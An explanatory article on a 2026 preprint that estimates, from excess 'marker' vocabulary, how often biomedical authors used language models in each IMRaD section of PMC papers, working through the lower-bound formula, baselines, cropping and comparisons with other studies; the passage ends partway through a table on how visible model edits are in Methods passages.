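# Where traces of language models appear in biomedical papers, section by section

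## What was found, and what do the terms mean?

In August 2026 Lena Holzwarth, Rita González-Márquez and Dmitry Kobak posted a preprint (a paper made public before journal publication) on how often biomedical researchers write with large language models, systems such as ChatGPT that generate or rewrite text. They compared passages of equal length from papers dated December 2025 and estimated that authors had used a model to write or edit 68% of the passages from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections. They based the estimate on word counts. Certain words have become much more common in papers since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the three researchers calculated how many passages a model must have written or edited to account for the rise.

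The preprint covers nearly 1.2 million papers from 2017 onwards, all with sections titled Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion. The papers come from PubMed Central (PMC), the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of full-text biomedical papers. Comparing sections requires the full text, which the library's better-known PubMed doesn't hold. PubMed is an index of citations, mostly with abstracts, and contained more than 37 million of them at the end of 2023.

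A long section is more likely than a short one to contain any given word. In this collection, the median Methods section has 1,270 words and the median abstract has 248. To compare sections fairly, the researchers took a randomly placed 255-word passage, called a crop, from each one.

### The parts of a biomedical paper

Most reports of original medical research have an abstract followed by four sections: Introduction, Methods, Results, and Discussion (IMRaD). The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations on what belongs in each part. According to its *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, the order reflects the process of discovery, from question to procedure to outcome to interpretation. The sentences in the table come from an invented trial of tarvexin, an invented migraine drug.

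| Part | What authors do there | A sentence from the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Condense the whole paper | In 240 adults with chronic migraine, tarvexin reduced monthly migraine days by 1.5 more than placebo, a modest benefit. |
| Introduction | Place the study among earlier work and state its aim | Many patients stop taking preventive drugs because of side effects, and no trial has yet compared tarvexin with placebo. |
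| Methods | Describe what they did | We randomly assigned 240 adults to tarvexin 50 mg or placebo, once daily for 12 weeks. |
| Results | Report the data | Monthly migraine days fell by 4.1 in the tarvexin group (n = 120) and by 2.6 in the placebo group (n = 120). |
| Discussion | Interpret the data | These results suggest that tarvexin could help patients who tolerate other drugs poorly, although 12 weeks is too short to show whether the benefit lasts. |

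The Methods sentence leaves little room for rewording because another researcher should be able to repeat the trial from it. The dose, the number of patients and the word "randomly" all have to stay. ICMJE also asks authors to limit the section to what they knew when they wrote the study plan, which keeps out opinions about the outcome. Results sentences are nearly as constrained. ICMJE asks for absolute numbers alongside percentages in that section, and warns against loose use of words with technical meanings in statistics, such as "significant" and "normal".

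In a Discussion, by contrast, researchers propose mechanisms, compare the findings with other evidence, admit limitations and consider what doctors or policymakers should do. The tarvexin sentence could begin "Our findings indicate", "Taken together, these data point to" or in many other ways without changing the facts of the trial. It also contains a judgement, that the drug "could help", which does not follow from the numbers alone. Introductions allow some of the same freedom in wording, because researchers have to argue that a problem matters. The abstract mixes all of these kinds of sentence in a small space, and it is the only part of the paper that many people read.

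### Traces and marker words

A trace is a statistical sign that a language model wrote or edited a published text. The traces in the preprint are single words, and the idea of looking for them this way comes from earlier work by two of its authors. In a revision of *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* that covers all of 2024, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) searched 15.1 million PubMed abstracts for words that had suddenly become more common than their past use would predict.

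Some words had also risen suddenly in earlier years. "Zika" appeared about 40 times as often as expected in 2017, and "lockdown" and "pandemic" rose sharply after 2020. These are content words, which name what a paper is about. In 2024, by contrast, 379 of the 454 words that stood out were style words, which can be used in a paper on any subject, and two-thirds of these were verbs. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected and "underscores" almost 14 times, while the common word "potential" appeared in an additional 5.2% of all abstracts.

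A marker word is a style word whose frequency rose after language models came into use. A writing tool that cardiologists and geneticists can all open in a browser would lead both groups to start using "underscores" within the same two years, whereas an outbreak or a new laboratory technique would not.

A marker word in one paper is very weak evidence, because people used all of these words before 2022. Suppose that a certain word used to appear in 10 of every 100 abstracts and now appears in 15. About ten of those 15 would have had the word anyway, and the word alone doesn't show which ones. Across a whole literature, the same excess is hard to dismiss. PubMed indexes around 1.5 million papers a year, so the 5.2% excess for "potential" comes to roughly 78,000 abstracts. The absence of marker words is no better as evidence about a single text, since a model can rewrite a paragraph without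 using any of them. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) describes its own estimate, which also rests on marker words, as "a property of the population rather than a verdict on any one paper".

AI detectors are classifiers that researchers or companies train to judge whether a particular text or passage is machine-written. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) rejects them as a way to measure model use in a literature, arguing that they are unreliable on edited or paraphrased text and biased against people who write English as a second language. That bias would be serious in biomedicine, because about two in three papers in the preprint's data that record the first author's country come from countries without a native English-speaking majority.

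Counting words over a whole literature has its own weaknesses. Researchers who read a lot of model-written prose may start to write "crucial" and "underscores" unaided, and a word count cannot separate them from researchers who used a model. Kobak and colleagues hypothesise that this effect is much smaller and slower than the direct effect of using a model. Authors can also learn which words give them away, and a word count will miss their use of a model if they remove every marker word. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* summarises earlier work which found that the frequency of "delve" fell after the word became notorious, while less discussed marker words kept rising.

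### Editing and drafting

Researchers use models for editing, which means rewording or translating text the author has already written, and for drafting, which means producing new text from notes, data or a prompt. Both uses can produce the same sentence.

Suppose a researcher on the tarvexin trial writes, "Our results show that tarvexin could help people who sleep badly." She asks a model to improve the English, and it returns, "These findings underscore the potential of tarvexin to benefit individuals with poor sleep." Her colleague gives the model only notes, "tarvexin, poor sleepers, improved, promising", asks for a sentence for the Discussion, and receives exactly the same one. The words "findings", "underscore" and "potential" appear in print either way, but she had made the claim herself before the model edited it, while the model composed his from the notes.

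The example is made up, but experiments support the part about editing. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024), researchers gave research abstracts to GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, with only the instruction "Revise the following sentences". Every marker word they tracked became more frequent. Saad and Ting found a similar pattern in astronomy papers whose authors state that they used a language model, almost always for grammar, clarity or language editing. Marker words appeared in these papers at 2.6 to 6.8 times the background rate, compared with 1.05 to 1.2 times for neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift". These declarations are weaker evidence than the experiment, where the instruction is known, because authors may understate what they asked a model to do.

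Editing leaves so much behind partly because models edit heavily. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human and machine revisions of a set of essays by measuring how far the mix of words shifted from the first draft (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the mix is unchanged). Human revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while revisions by three models told to make general edits averaged 0.476. A methods paragraph full of doses and gene names presumably gives a model less to replace than an essay does.

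Text drafted by a model tends to keep its marker words even after a person edits it. Participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) revised model-written text to make it sound like themselves, but did not often remove the words associated with models. A list of marker words suits particular models and kinds of writing. In this study, "delve" never appeared in the model's text or anyone else's, and the words that did set the model's text apart included "exploring" and "understanding".

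Editing and drafting do differ in other respects. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) measures features of a whole text, such as the variety of its vocabulary and its entropy (roughly, how unpredictable it is). Across eight models and five kinds of writing, text generated by a model scored higher than human writing on both. Text that a model had only edited had slightly more variety than human writing but lower entropy, and was much harder to tell from human writing. Measurements richer than a word list may therefore be able to separate drafting from editing. The preprint's 68% is based only on whether a text contains at least one word from a chosen set, so it includes both Discussions that a model polished and Discussions that a model composed.

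### Papers, passages and sentences

The share of the literature that involves a language model can be measured in papers, passages or sentences, and the results can differ widely. Imagine 100 papers of 20 passages each, which at 255 words a passage is about the length of the median paper in the preprint. In 80 of these papers, a model was used on five passages. In each of those passages, the model wrote two of the ten sentences and tidied up the rest.

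Then 80% of the papers contain some model use, as do 20% of the passages (400 of 2,000), and a model wrote 4% of the sentences (800 of 20,000). All three figures describe the same 100 papers, and any of them could appear in a headline.

The preprint gives separate figures for papers and for passages. It estimates that 89% of whole papers show model use, compared with 32% of Methods passages. The figure for papers is much higher because a paper counts if its author used a model anywhere in it. Likewise, more than half of complete Methods sections show model use, but only about a third of the passages cut from them do. The comparison between Discussion (68%) and Methods (32%) uses passages for both. The method does not measure the share of sentences written by a model, so the 68% does not mean that models wrote two-thirds of the text of Discussions.

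Two studies that both count papers can also measure different things. Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports on work by Richard She, who ran the AI detector Pangram over thousands of biomedical articles. Of the papers from 2025, 12.4% contained at least one passage that the detector classified as AI-written, far below the preprint's 89%. A paper counts towards the 12.4% only if a passage reads as machine-written, whereas a few words left over from a light edit can be enough to count towards the 89%. The two collections of papers also differ, and the 12.4% covers all of 2025 while the 89% is for December. The difference in what counts as use probably explains the largest part of the gap, though it is hard to say how much each difference contributes.

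Light editing by a language model can have little effect on some measurements. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) tested this with a mixture model, which estimates the machine-written share of a collection by comparing its words with those of known human and known machine text. When ChatGPT corrected only the typos and grammar in every review in a set of peer reviews, the estimate rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

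## How does the study turn word counts into a share of papers?

Few authors say whether they used a language model, so Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, estimate use from vocabulary. They compare how many texts contain certain words with how many would have contained them if language models had never been released. A text can be an abstract, a section, a 255-word crop or a whole paper.

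The study uses the 379 style words from the earlier search of PubMed abstracts. In that search, Kobak and colleagues projected the 2024 frequencies of about 26,700 words from their frequencies in 2021 and 2022. They selected words whose share of abstracts exceeded the projection by more than one percentage point, along with rarer words whose frequency was high enough relative to the projection. They then sorted the selected words by hand into content words and style words, without seeing the year in which each had stood out. Different forms of a word, such as "delves" and "delving", count separately. Almost all of the 379 words had also become more common in PMC abstracts by 2025, so the new study kept the list unchanged.

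### The observed share and the expected share

For any word, q is the share of texts that contain it at least once, so a paper that uses "these" forty times counts the same as one that uses it once.

The expected share, p_human, is what q would be if nobody used a model. Since nobody can observe it for 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate it by fitting a straight line to the word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 (60 monthly points, or five yearly ones) and extending the line to 2025. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that period, too late to affect many of the papers in it.

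The study's example is the word "these", which appeared in 50% of PMC abstracts from December 2025. The line puts the expected share at 33%, so the simple gap is 17 percentage points. If people's own habits followed the line, authors must have used a model on at least 17% of abstracts to account for the gap. The true share has to be higher, because some authors who used a model would have written "these" anyway, and some received text from the model that did not contain it.

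### A tighter lower bound

Let β be the share of texts that a model wrote or edited, and p_LLM the share of those texts that contain the word. The observed share then mixes two groups:

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

Subtracting p_human from both sides leaves q − p_human = β × (p_LLM − p_human), and so

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

The counts give q and the line gives p_human, but p_LLM is unknown because nobody knows which texts were written with a model's help. Researchers can try to measure it by asking a model to write or revise abstracts and counting the words in the output. Two earlier studies did this for computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and arrived at 35% and 18%. Holzwarth and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that the answer depends heavily on the choice of models and prompts.

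They use only the fact that a share cannot exceed 1. Putting 1 in place of p_LLM makes the denominator as large as it can be, and the result as small as it can be:

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

For "these", this gives 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, against 17% from the simple gap.

The formula is easier to understand by counting the abstracts that lack the word. Out of every 100 abstracts, 67 were expected to lack "these", but only 50 did, a drop of about a quarter. If models put "these" into every abstract they helped write, the remaining 50 would all have been written without a model, so a drop of a quarter would mean that a quarter of authors had used one. But models often write without "these", so some of the 50 were also written with a model, and the true share is above 25%.

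### From one word to hundreds

A single word gives a weak bound because p_LLM is far below 1. Counting every text that contains at least one word from a large set gives a stronger bound. The table shows the effect for 1,000 invented abstracts. A model wrote or edited 600 of them, so the true β is 60%.

| Words in the set | Share of unassisted abstracts with at least one (p_human) | Share of assisted abstracts with at least one (p_LLM) | Share of all abstracts (q) | Simple gap | Tighter bound |
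|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 42% | 12 points | 17% |
| 20 | 60% | 90% | 78% | 18 points | 45% |
| 100 | 80% | 99% | 91.4% | 11.4 points | 57% |

With 100 marker words, 80 of the 400 unassisted abstracts and 6 of the 600 assisted ones contain none of them. That makes 86 marker-free abstracts, but without model use, 200 would be expected. The shortfall is 57%, close to the true 60%. The simple gap has shrunk because 80% of abstracts would contain a marker word anyway, so it cannot exceed 20 points even if every author uses a model.

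Real papers show a similar pattern. To compare countries, the team used a fixed set of 251 marker words. In 2022, 83% of full papers contained at least one of them, and in 2025, 95% did. The rise is only 12 points, but the share of papers without any marker word fell from 17% to 5%, so the formula estimates model use at 68%.

How far the bound falls short depends on the marker-free texts in both groups. Dividing the bound by the true β gives

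1 − (1 − p_LLM) / (1 − p_human)

The preprint treats its highest bound as an estimate because q is usually close to 1 at that point, so p_LLM is close to 1 too. That argument is incomplete because p_human is then high as well. If 90% of unassisted texts and 97% of assisted texts contain a marker word, the bound is only 70% of the true share, so a true share of 60% would come out as 42%. The bound is close to the true share only if texts without marker words are far rarer among assisted texts than among unassisted ones, and that may not hold equally in every section of a paper.

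### Choosing the set of words

Adding words to the set helps until nearly every human-written text contains at least one of them. The formula then divides one tiny number by another, so a slight error in the line can change the result a lot.

Holzwarth and colleagues therefore sort the 379 words by their frequency in 2024 and try 19 cut-offs, each of which includes all the words rarer than a certain frequency. A low cut-off includes only unusual words, which many model-edited texts don't contain. In abstracts, the 200 rarest marker words together gave a bound of 11% for December 2025, less than the word "these" gives alone. Higher cut-offs also include the common words.

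For each set they calculate a standard error, the typical size of the random error in the bound. It has two sources, the chance variation in a finite number of texts and the uncertainty of the fitted line. The usual approximation for combining them (the delta method) is

Var(bound) ≈ Var(q) / (1 − p_human)² + (1 − q)² × Var(p_human) / (1 − p_human)⁴

where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard error. With n texts, Var(q) is q(1 − q)/n, which is very small when n is around 100,000. The uncertainty of the line matters more, because of the fourth power in the denominator. For "these", an error of one point in p_human moves the bound by about 1.1 points. For a set that 95% of texts should contain and 98% do contain, the same error moves it by about 8 points.

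The team discards every set whose standard error is above 0.025 (2.5 percentage points) and any set that at least 99.9% of human-written texts should contain. It takes the highest bound among the remaining sets as its estimate, β̂. The team chooses the cut-off separately for each part of the paper, using the 2025 data, and applies it to all other months and years. Picking the highest of several noisy figures tends to select one that is too high by chance, but with standard errors this small the effect is probably one or two percentage points.

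### Testing the method on simulated texts

To check the procedure, the researchers simulated texts for which they knew the true β. Each run had 100,000 texts, close to the number of papers per year in their collection, and 500 marker words. They gave each word its own frequency in human writing, 4% on average, and made it between 1.5 and 6 times as common in model-assisted writing. They varied β from 0 to 1 and ran the selection procedure for each value. The estimate was always within 0.02 of the true β, while the largest simple gap was far below it.

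The simulated texts were easier to handle than real ones. The researchers took the expected frequencies directly from simulated texts without model use, so they did not have to extrapolate a trend or account for drift in human vocabulary. They also drew each word independently and gave every assisted text the same boost. Under those conditions, a set that 80% of unassisted texts contain would appear in more than 99% of assisted ones, and the bound is almost certain to be tight. In real papers, one author may ask a model for a new paragraph while another asks it to fix the commas, and the second paper may gain no marker words. The simulation is good evidence that the arithmetic and the selection rule work when the assumptions hold, but it cannot test whether they hold for biomedical papers.

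### How much depends on the baseline

Holzwarth and colleagues call the straight line their central assumption. If people have picked up the words that models overuse, p_human is above the line and the estimate is too high. This has happened in speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, screened to leave out scripted talk, and found that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became abruptly more common after ChatGPT's release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants adopted some of a chatbot's words after a brief exchange with it. Writers who avoid the words that models overuse push the estimate down. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but expect direct editing to outweigh both.

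However, a modest change in how people write would affect the estimate. The 68% estimate for the set of 251 words implies that about 84% of full papers would have contained at least one of them in 2025 without language models. If that share were actually 90%, the estimate would drop to about 50%. The reported standard errors, mostly two or three percentage points, account for noise around a straight-line trend but not for a change in its slope.

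The estimate depends heavily on the choice of baseline, as a study of astronomy papers shows. Assuming that marker words would have continued along their earlier trend without language models, Saad and Ting used a different statistical model to estimate that authors had used a language model in 54% of astronomy papers from 2025. Their estimate rose to 80% when they held the baseline at its 2020 level. Marker words were already becoming more common before 2020, so a continuing trend accounts for part of the later increase. On this evidence, the straight line is the more cautious choice, though that baseline would still be too low if people picked up the words from models.

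Saad and Ting also ran the biomedical team's estimator on their own full texts, and the result is the most serious challenge to it so far. With 38 marker words, the estimator put model use in 2025 at 47%. With ten neutral words such as "galaxy" and "temperature", which language models would not be expected to overuse, it gave 51% when the correct answer was zero. Saad and Ting attribute this error to longer papers. The median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, which gave every word more chances to appear. Fitting a straight line should account for some of this growth, but in astronomy it evidently left much of it unaccounted for.

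The biomedical preprint reports no such test with neutral words, so its figures for whole papers and whole sections could be too high if biomedical papers have also been getting longer faster than the line allows for. The crops avoid most of this problem because they are the same length in every year, so the comparison between Discussion and Methods is more reliable than the 89% for whole papers.

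The figure for all papers can also come out too high because the formula assumes that authors who use a model would otherwise have used marker words as often as everyone else. In 2022, at least one of the 251 marker words appeared in 92% of papers from countries with a majority of native English speakers, and in 79% of papers from other countries. Authors in those other countries also use models more, in an estimated 72% of papers in 2025 compared with 37%. The formula counts how many marker-free papers have disappeared, and most of those would have come from these authors. Weighting the two groups' estimates by their number of papers gives an average of about 61%, while applying the formula to the whole collection with the same words gives 68%. The paper counts cover 2017 to 2025, so the balance in 2025 may be somewhat different, but only a very large shift would close the gap.

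The estimate is a lower bound only if the baseline is right. Texts that a model edited without leaving marker words make the estimate too low, while longer papers, borrowed vocabulary and uneven adoption can make it too high.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

The preprint's figures are well above most earlier ones. The table sets its overall results beside the two studies closest to it in method.

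| Study | Texts | Method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | Simple gap | | at least 13.5% | |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | PMC abstracts | Highest stable bound (β̂) | 9% | 31% | 53% |
| Siler | Full papers in several fields | Overlap of word rates | 12% | 36% | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | PMC full papers | Highest stable bound (β̂) | 19% | 52% | 77% |

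Kobak and colleagues published the 13.5% estimate in *Science Advances* in July 2025 and presented it as a minimum. They calculated the simple gap for two separate sets of words and averaged the results. A set of 291 rare words, each found in fewer than 2% of abstracts, gave 13.6%, and a set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", gave 13.4%. The simple gap can never exceed the share of texts that would have lacked the words without language models, so very large sets can't improve the estimate in the way they do with the newer formula.

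A minimum of 13.5% and an estimate of 31% for the same year are compatible. Other studies that used the simple gap put 2024 at 12% to 16%, even for full papers. Holzwarth and colleagues say their own results differ because the simple gap systematically underestimates the share. Part of the difference may have other causes. The newer study covers open-access papers with a standard set of sections, while PubMed includes many other kinds. The earlier projection was also more cautious because it kept each word's expected frequency at or above its 2022 level, whereas a fitted line can slope downwards.

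In *The Diffusion of Large Language Models in Published Academic Articles* (2026), Kyle Siler scored 7.3 million full texts, published from 2020 to 2025 by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS, on how often they used any of 228 words whose use rose sharply after 2022. He counted occurrences in proportion to length, which avoids the problem that long papers caused in astronomy. He estimated that a language model had influenced 57% of articles from 2025, ranging from those with subtle traces to those a model had mostly or entirely generated.

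Holzwarth and colleagues argue that 57% is too low. They say the method compares the spread of scores before and after 2022 and counts the part that no longer overlaps as model use. This gives the correct share only if human and model-assisted papers never have the same score, but many do. Suppose that 20% of human-written papers and 70% of model-assisted papers have a high score, and that authors used a model on 60% of all papers. High scores would then rise from 20% to 50% of papers, and the method would give an estimate of 30%, half the true share, because the other assisted papers have scores that were already common before 2022.

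The objection is sound, and overlap of this kind can only lower the result, but it may not explain the whole difference between 57% and 77%. Siler's articles include fields outside biomedicine, and the use of models varies widely between academic fields. The 77% also comes from whole papers, where growing length may have inflated the count.

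## How much model use did the study estimate in each section?

Holzwarth and colleagues started from a bulk download of 7,125,722 open-access papers in PMC, dated up to 31 December 2025. They kept papers in English that had a publication date, an abstract and all four IMRaD sections, and dropped a paper if its abstract or any of those sections was shorter than 250 characters (about 40 words). This left 1,602,404 papers, fewer than one in four. All the section estimates come from the 1,194,287 of these that date from 2017 or later.

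Journals use different headings, so the team standardised them. "Findings" and "Experimental results" became Results, "Data" and "Experimental methods" became Methods, and text before the first heading became the Introduction. Rules like these will put some text in the wrong section. Misplaced text makes sections look more alike, so it is more likely to have shrunk the measured gap between Discussion and Methods than to have created it.

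Every paper had to have all four sections, so the comparison of Methods and Discussion sections covers the same authors, countries and journals. In an archive that mixed four-section papers with essays and commentaries, the discursive text would come from different people than the technical text.

### Which papers are missing

According to PubMed Central's *PMC Open Access Subset*, the subset holds articles and preprints under Creative Commons or similar licences, but many papers in PMC have stricter terms. The study therefore leaves out paywalled papers and some that are free to read in PMC but may not be downloaded in bulk. *Scientific Reports* has the most papers in the sample (8.1%), followed by *Nature Communications* (4.7%) and *PLoS ONE* (3.9%). All three journals cover many fields. Another 1.8% of the sample are preprints, and a few of these papers count twice because PMC keeps the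 preprint after a journal publishes the article.

Open-access journals probably contain more model-assisted writing than other journals. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) used mostly abstracts to estimate the AI-written share of 5.2 million papers from 5,114 leading journals in all fields. The share grew faster in journals where at least half of the articles were open access. It was also higher at MDPI and Frontiers, which publish only open-access journals, than at Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley.

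Kobak and colleagues had found a similar difference in PubMed abstracts from 2024. They estimated that models were used in at least 21% of abstracts in MDPI journals and 20% in Frontiers journals, compared with 7% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined. They caution that selective journals take longer to publish, so a rise in model use appears there later. Some authors in those journals may also be better at removing words that models overuse. A sample with more paywalled journals would still probably have given lower figures.

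The study also leaves out most reviews, the other large omission, because they don't follow the four-section order. This probably lowers the estimate. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, searched 2.4 million open-access full texts from PMC for twelve marker words. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of reviews with some form of "underscore" rose from 4.2% to 44%, compared with a rise from 3.2% to 29.9% in research papers and from 1.1% to 27.9% in case reports. Kousha and Thelwall point out that reviews tend to be longer, so length may explain part of the difference.

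We can't tell from these numbers which omission matters more. *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the preprint, quotes outside researchers who found the high figures plausible but warned that the sample may not represent the scientific literature as a whole. That warning casts more doubt on the overall level of use than on the order of the sections, although the size of the gap between sections could well be different in, say, *The Lancet*.

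### The estimates for December 2025

The table gives the estimated share of texts that a model wrote or edited, first for complete texts and then for 255-word crops. The median lengths are for the whole collection.

| Part of the paper | Median length in words | Complete text | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 248 | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 595 | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 1,270 | 54% | 32% |
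| Results | 1,852 | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 1,179 | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 5,156 | 89% | 40% |

Most of the news coverage was about the 89% figure. 王 reports that Kobak first thought the team had miscalculated, but repeated checks persuaded him otherwise. The 89% is the figure in the table most susceptible to the error that growing paper length caused in astronomy.

### Why length matters

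Length also distorts comparisons between complete sections, even if papers haven't grown. A long section gives its author more places to use a model, and one use is enough for the section to count.

Longer sections are more likely to contain some model use, even if authors use models at the same rate throughout a paper. Suppose that authors use a model on 20% of 255-word passages in every section, deciding independently for each passage. A median Introduction is a little over two passages long, so about 41% of Introductions would contain some model use. A median Results section is about seven passages long, so the share would be about 80%, and model use would seem twice as common in the Results. In practice, someone who has just pasted one paragraph into a chatbot is likely to paste the next one too, which makes the distortion smaller than in this example but doesn't remove it.

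Cropping removes the advantage of the longer sections, and placing the crops at random keeps them from always including the opening of a Discussion or the statistics at the end of a Methods section. The researchers used the whole text if it had fewer than 255 words. More than half of the abstracts were this short, so cropping hardly changes the figure for abstracts. The researchers call the crops paragraphs in the preprint's summary, but a crop can begin mid-sentence and run across two or three paragraphs.

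The correction matters most for the Results. In complete sections, the estimates for Results (58%) and Methods (54%) are so close that, with standard errors of two or three percentage points, the difference could be chance. In crops they are 14 points apart. The gap between the Introduction and the Results also grows, from 5 points in complete sections (63% and 58%) to 13 in crops. Methods is lowest in the crops, with Results about halfway between Methods and the Introduction, whereas in complete sections these three are similar and only the Discussion stands out.

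Correcting for length matters less when comparing the Discussion and Methods, because their median lengths differ by fewer than 100 words. The gap between their estimates still increases from 24 points for complete sections to 36 points for crops. Unequal length can't explain much of that increase, which must depend largely on how model-assisted passages are spread within each section.

### Interpretation is only part of the pattern

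The Discussion, where authors interpret their data, has the highest estimate of model use. But the abstract is only one point lower, and much of a typical abstract reports what the researchers did and found, so the estimates don't show that authors use models only for interpretation.

If model use depended only on the kind of sentence, an abstract that gave equal space to background, methods, results and conclusions should show about the average rate of the matching sections. Those rates are 59%, 32%, 46% and 68%, which average about 51%, but the actual rate for abstracts is 67%. The comparison is rough, because an abstract counts as assisted if a model changed any one of its four parts, while most crops from a long section contain only one kind of material. Still, interpretation alone doesn't easily explain the abstract's rate. It doesn't easily explain the Introduction's rate either, which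 is nearly twice that of Methods even though an Introduction has no findings to interpret yet.

The five estimates are better described as high where authors summarise or argue for readers who may not know the details, and lower where they record procedures and measurements. Even in Methods, where a model is least useful, the figure is 32% of passages.

### The 40% for a passage from anywhere in the paper

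The bottom right figure in the table, the direct estimate of 40% for full papers, seems inconsistent with the five section estimates. A random crop from a full paper falls in each section roughly in proportion to the section's length, so the direct estimate should be close to the average of the section estimates weighted by median length. That average is about 50%.

The formula can produce such a difference. It measures the drop in texts without marker words, so sections where people rarely use those words have more influence on the result. Suppose there are 100 passages from Methods and 100 from Discussions. Without models, 60 of the Methods passages and 20 of the Discussion passages would have no marker word. Authors then use a model on 30% of the Methods passages and 70% of the Discussion passages, and it always adds a marker word. The number of passages without one falls by 18 in Methods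 and by 14 in Discussions. That is 32 out of 80, so the formula gives 40%, although authors used a model on half of the 200 passages.

Real Methods sections probably contain fewer marker words than Discussions, since words like "crucial" and "insights" are rarely needed to describe a dosing schedule. The 40% is therefore likely too low as an average for the whole paper. Differences between countries raise the full-paper estimate in the same way.

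### From 2023 to 2025

The crops also show how the gap between Discussion and Methods developed.

| Papers dated | Discussion | Methods | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10% | 3% | 3.3 | 7 points |
| 2024 | 35% | 14% | 2.5 | 21 points |
| 2025 | 57% | 28% | 2.0 | 29 points |
| December 2025 only | 68% | 32% | 2.1 | 36 points |

From 2023 to 2025, the share of passages on which authors used a model grew about ninefold in Methods and nearly sixfold in Discussions. Use would grow faster in Methods if authors who first asked a model for help with their Discussion later used it on the rest of the paper, or if people who started later used it more evenly from the beginning. The gap between the two sections still widened, because the share rose by 47 percentage points in Discussions and only 25 in Methods.

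Neither the ratio nor the gap is a good guide on its own. The 2023 ratio depends on a very small figure for Methods. If the true figure were 2% or 4%, the ratio would be 5 or 2.5. The highest possible ratio also falls as use in Methods grows. With Methods at 32%, it is about 3.1, even if authors used a model on every Discussion passage. The gap is limited when use is low. It could not have been more than 10 percentage points in 2023, when only 10% of Discussion passages involved a model.

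Odds are less affected by these limits. The odds of model use are the share of passages with it divided by the share without it, so a share of 57% gives odds of 57/43, or 1.33. The odds for Discussions were 3.6 times those for Methods in 2023, 3.3 times in 2024 and 3.4 times in 2025. In December 2025 the ratio was 4.5, but errors of two or three percentage points in the monthly figures could account for most of that rise. On this measure, the gap between Discussions and Methods has stayed roughly constant while overall model use has grown.

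Model use in Methods has risen as it did in Discussions, but with a growing delay. If use in Discussions rose steadily from one yearly figure to the next, it passed 14% about ten months before use in Methods did, and 28% about fifteen months before.

These are all publication dates. He and Bu note that a paper takes several months or longer to get from submission to publication, so many of the papers from December 2025 were written in the first half of that year or earlier.

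## Is model editing easier to see in a Discussion than in Methods?

The gap between 68% and 32% could arise even if authors used a model equally often in both sections, because the estimates are based on marker words, and a model may add fewer of them to a Methods passage than to a Discussion passage.

Suppose an author on the invented tarvexin trial asks a model to polish the Methods sentence "We randomly assigned 240 adults to tarvexin 50 mg or placebo, once daily for 12 weeks." The model might return, "After randomization, 240 adults received either tarvexin 50 mg or placebo once daily for 12 weeks." This edit adds nothing that a count of words typical of model writing would pick up. The Discussion sentence from the same trial gained "findings", "underscore" and "potential" in a single edit.

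### How much weak traces would lower the estimate

The preprint's formula divides q − p_human by 1 − p_human. Since q − p_human equals β × (p_LLM − p_human), the result is

estimate = β × (p_LLM − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

We can call the fraction that multiplies β the visibility of model use. It is the share of passages that would otherwise contain no marker word but gain one when a model works on them, minus any passages that lose their only marker word. The estimate equals the true share when visibility is 1 and half the true share when visibility is 0.5.

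Suppose authors use a model on 50% of passages, and 60% of unassisted passages contain a marker word. If 98% of assisted passages contain one, visibility (the increase over unassisted passages divided by the largest possible increase) is 0.38/0.40, or 0.95, and the estimated share of assisted passages is about 48%. If only 85% do, visibility is 0.25/0.40, or 0.63, and the estimate is about 31%.

A difference of that kind could produce the whole gap in the preprint. If true use were 68% in both sections and p_human were 0.60 in Methods, a p_LLM of about 0.79 there would lower the Methods estimate to 32%. Of every 100 Methods passages that authors gave to a model, 60 would have had a marker word anyway, and the model would have added one to 19 of the other 40. The 0.60 is an assumption, but the required visibility would be 32/68, or 0.47, with a different value too.

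We can convert that figure into a number of words. If marker words occur independently, a passage that gains μ of them on average has probability e^(−μ) of gaining none, so visibility is 1 − e^(−μ).

| Marker words a model adds to a 255-word Methods passage, on average | Visibility | True use in Methods, given an estimate of 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 51% |
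| 0.64 | 0.47 | 68% |

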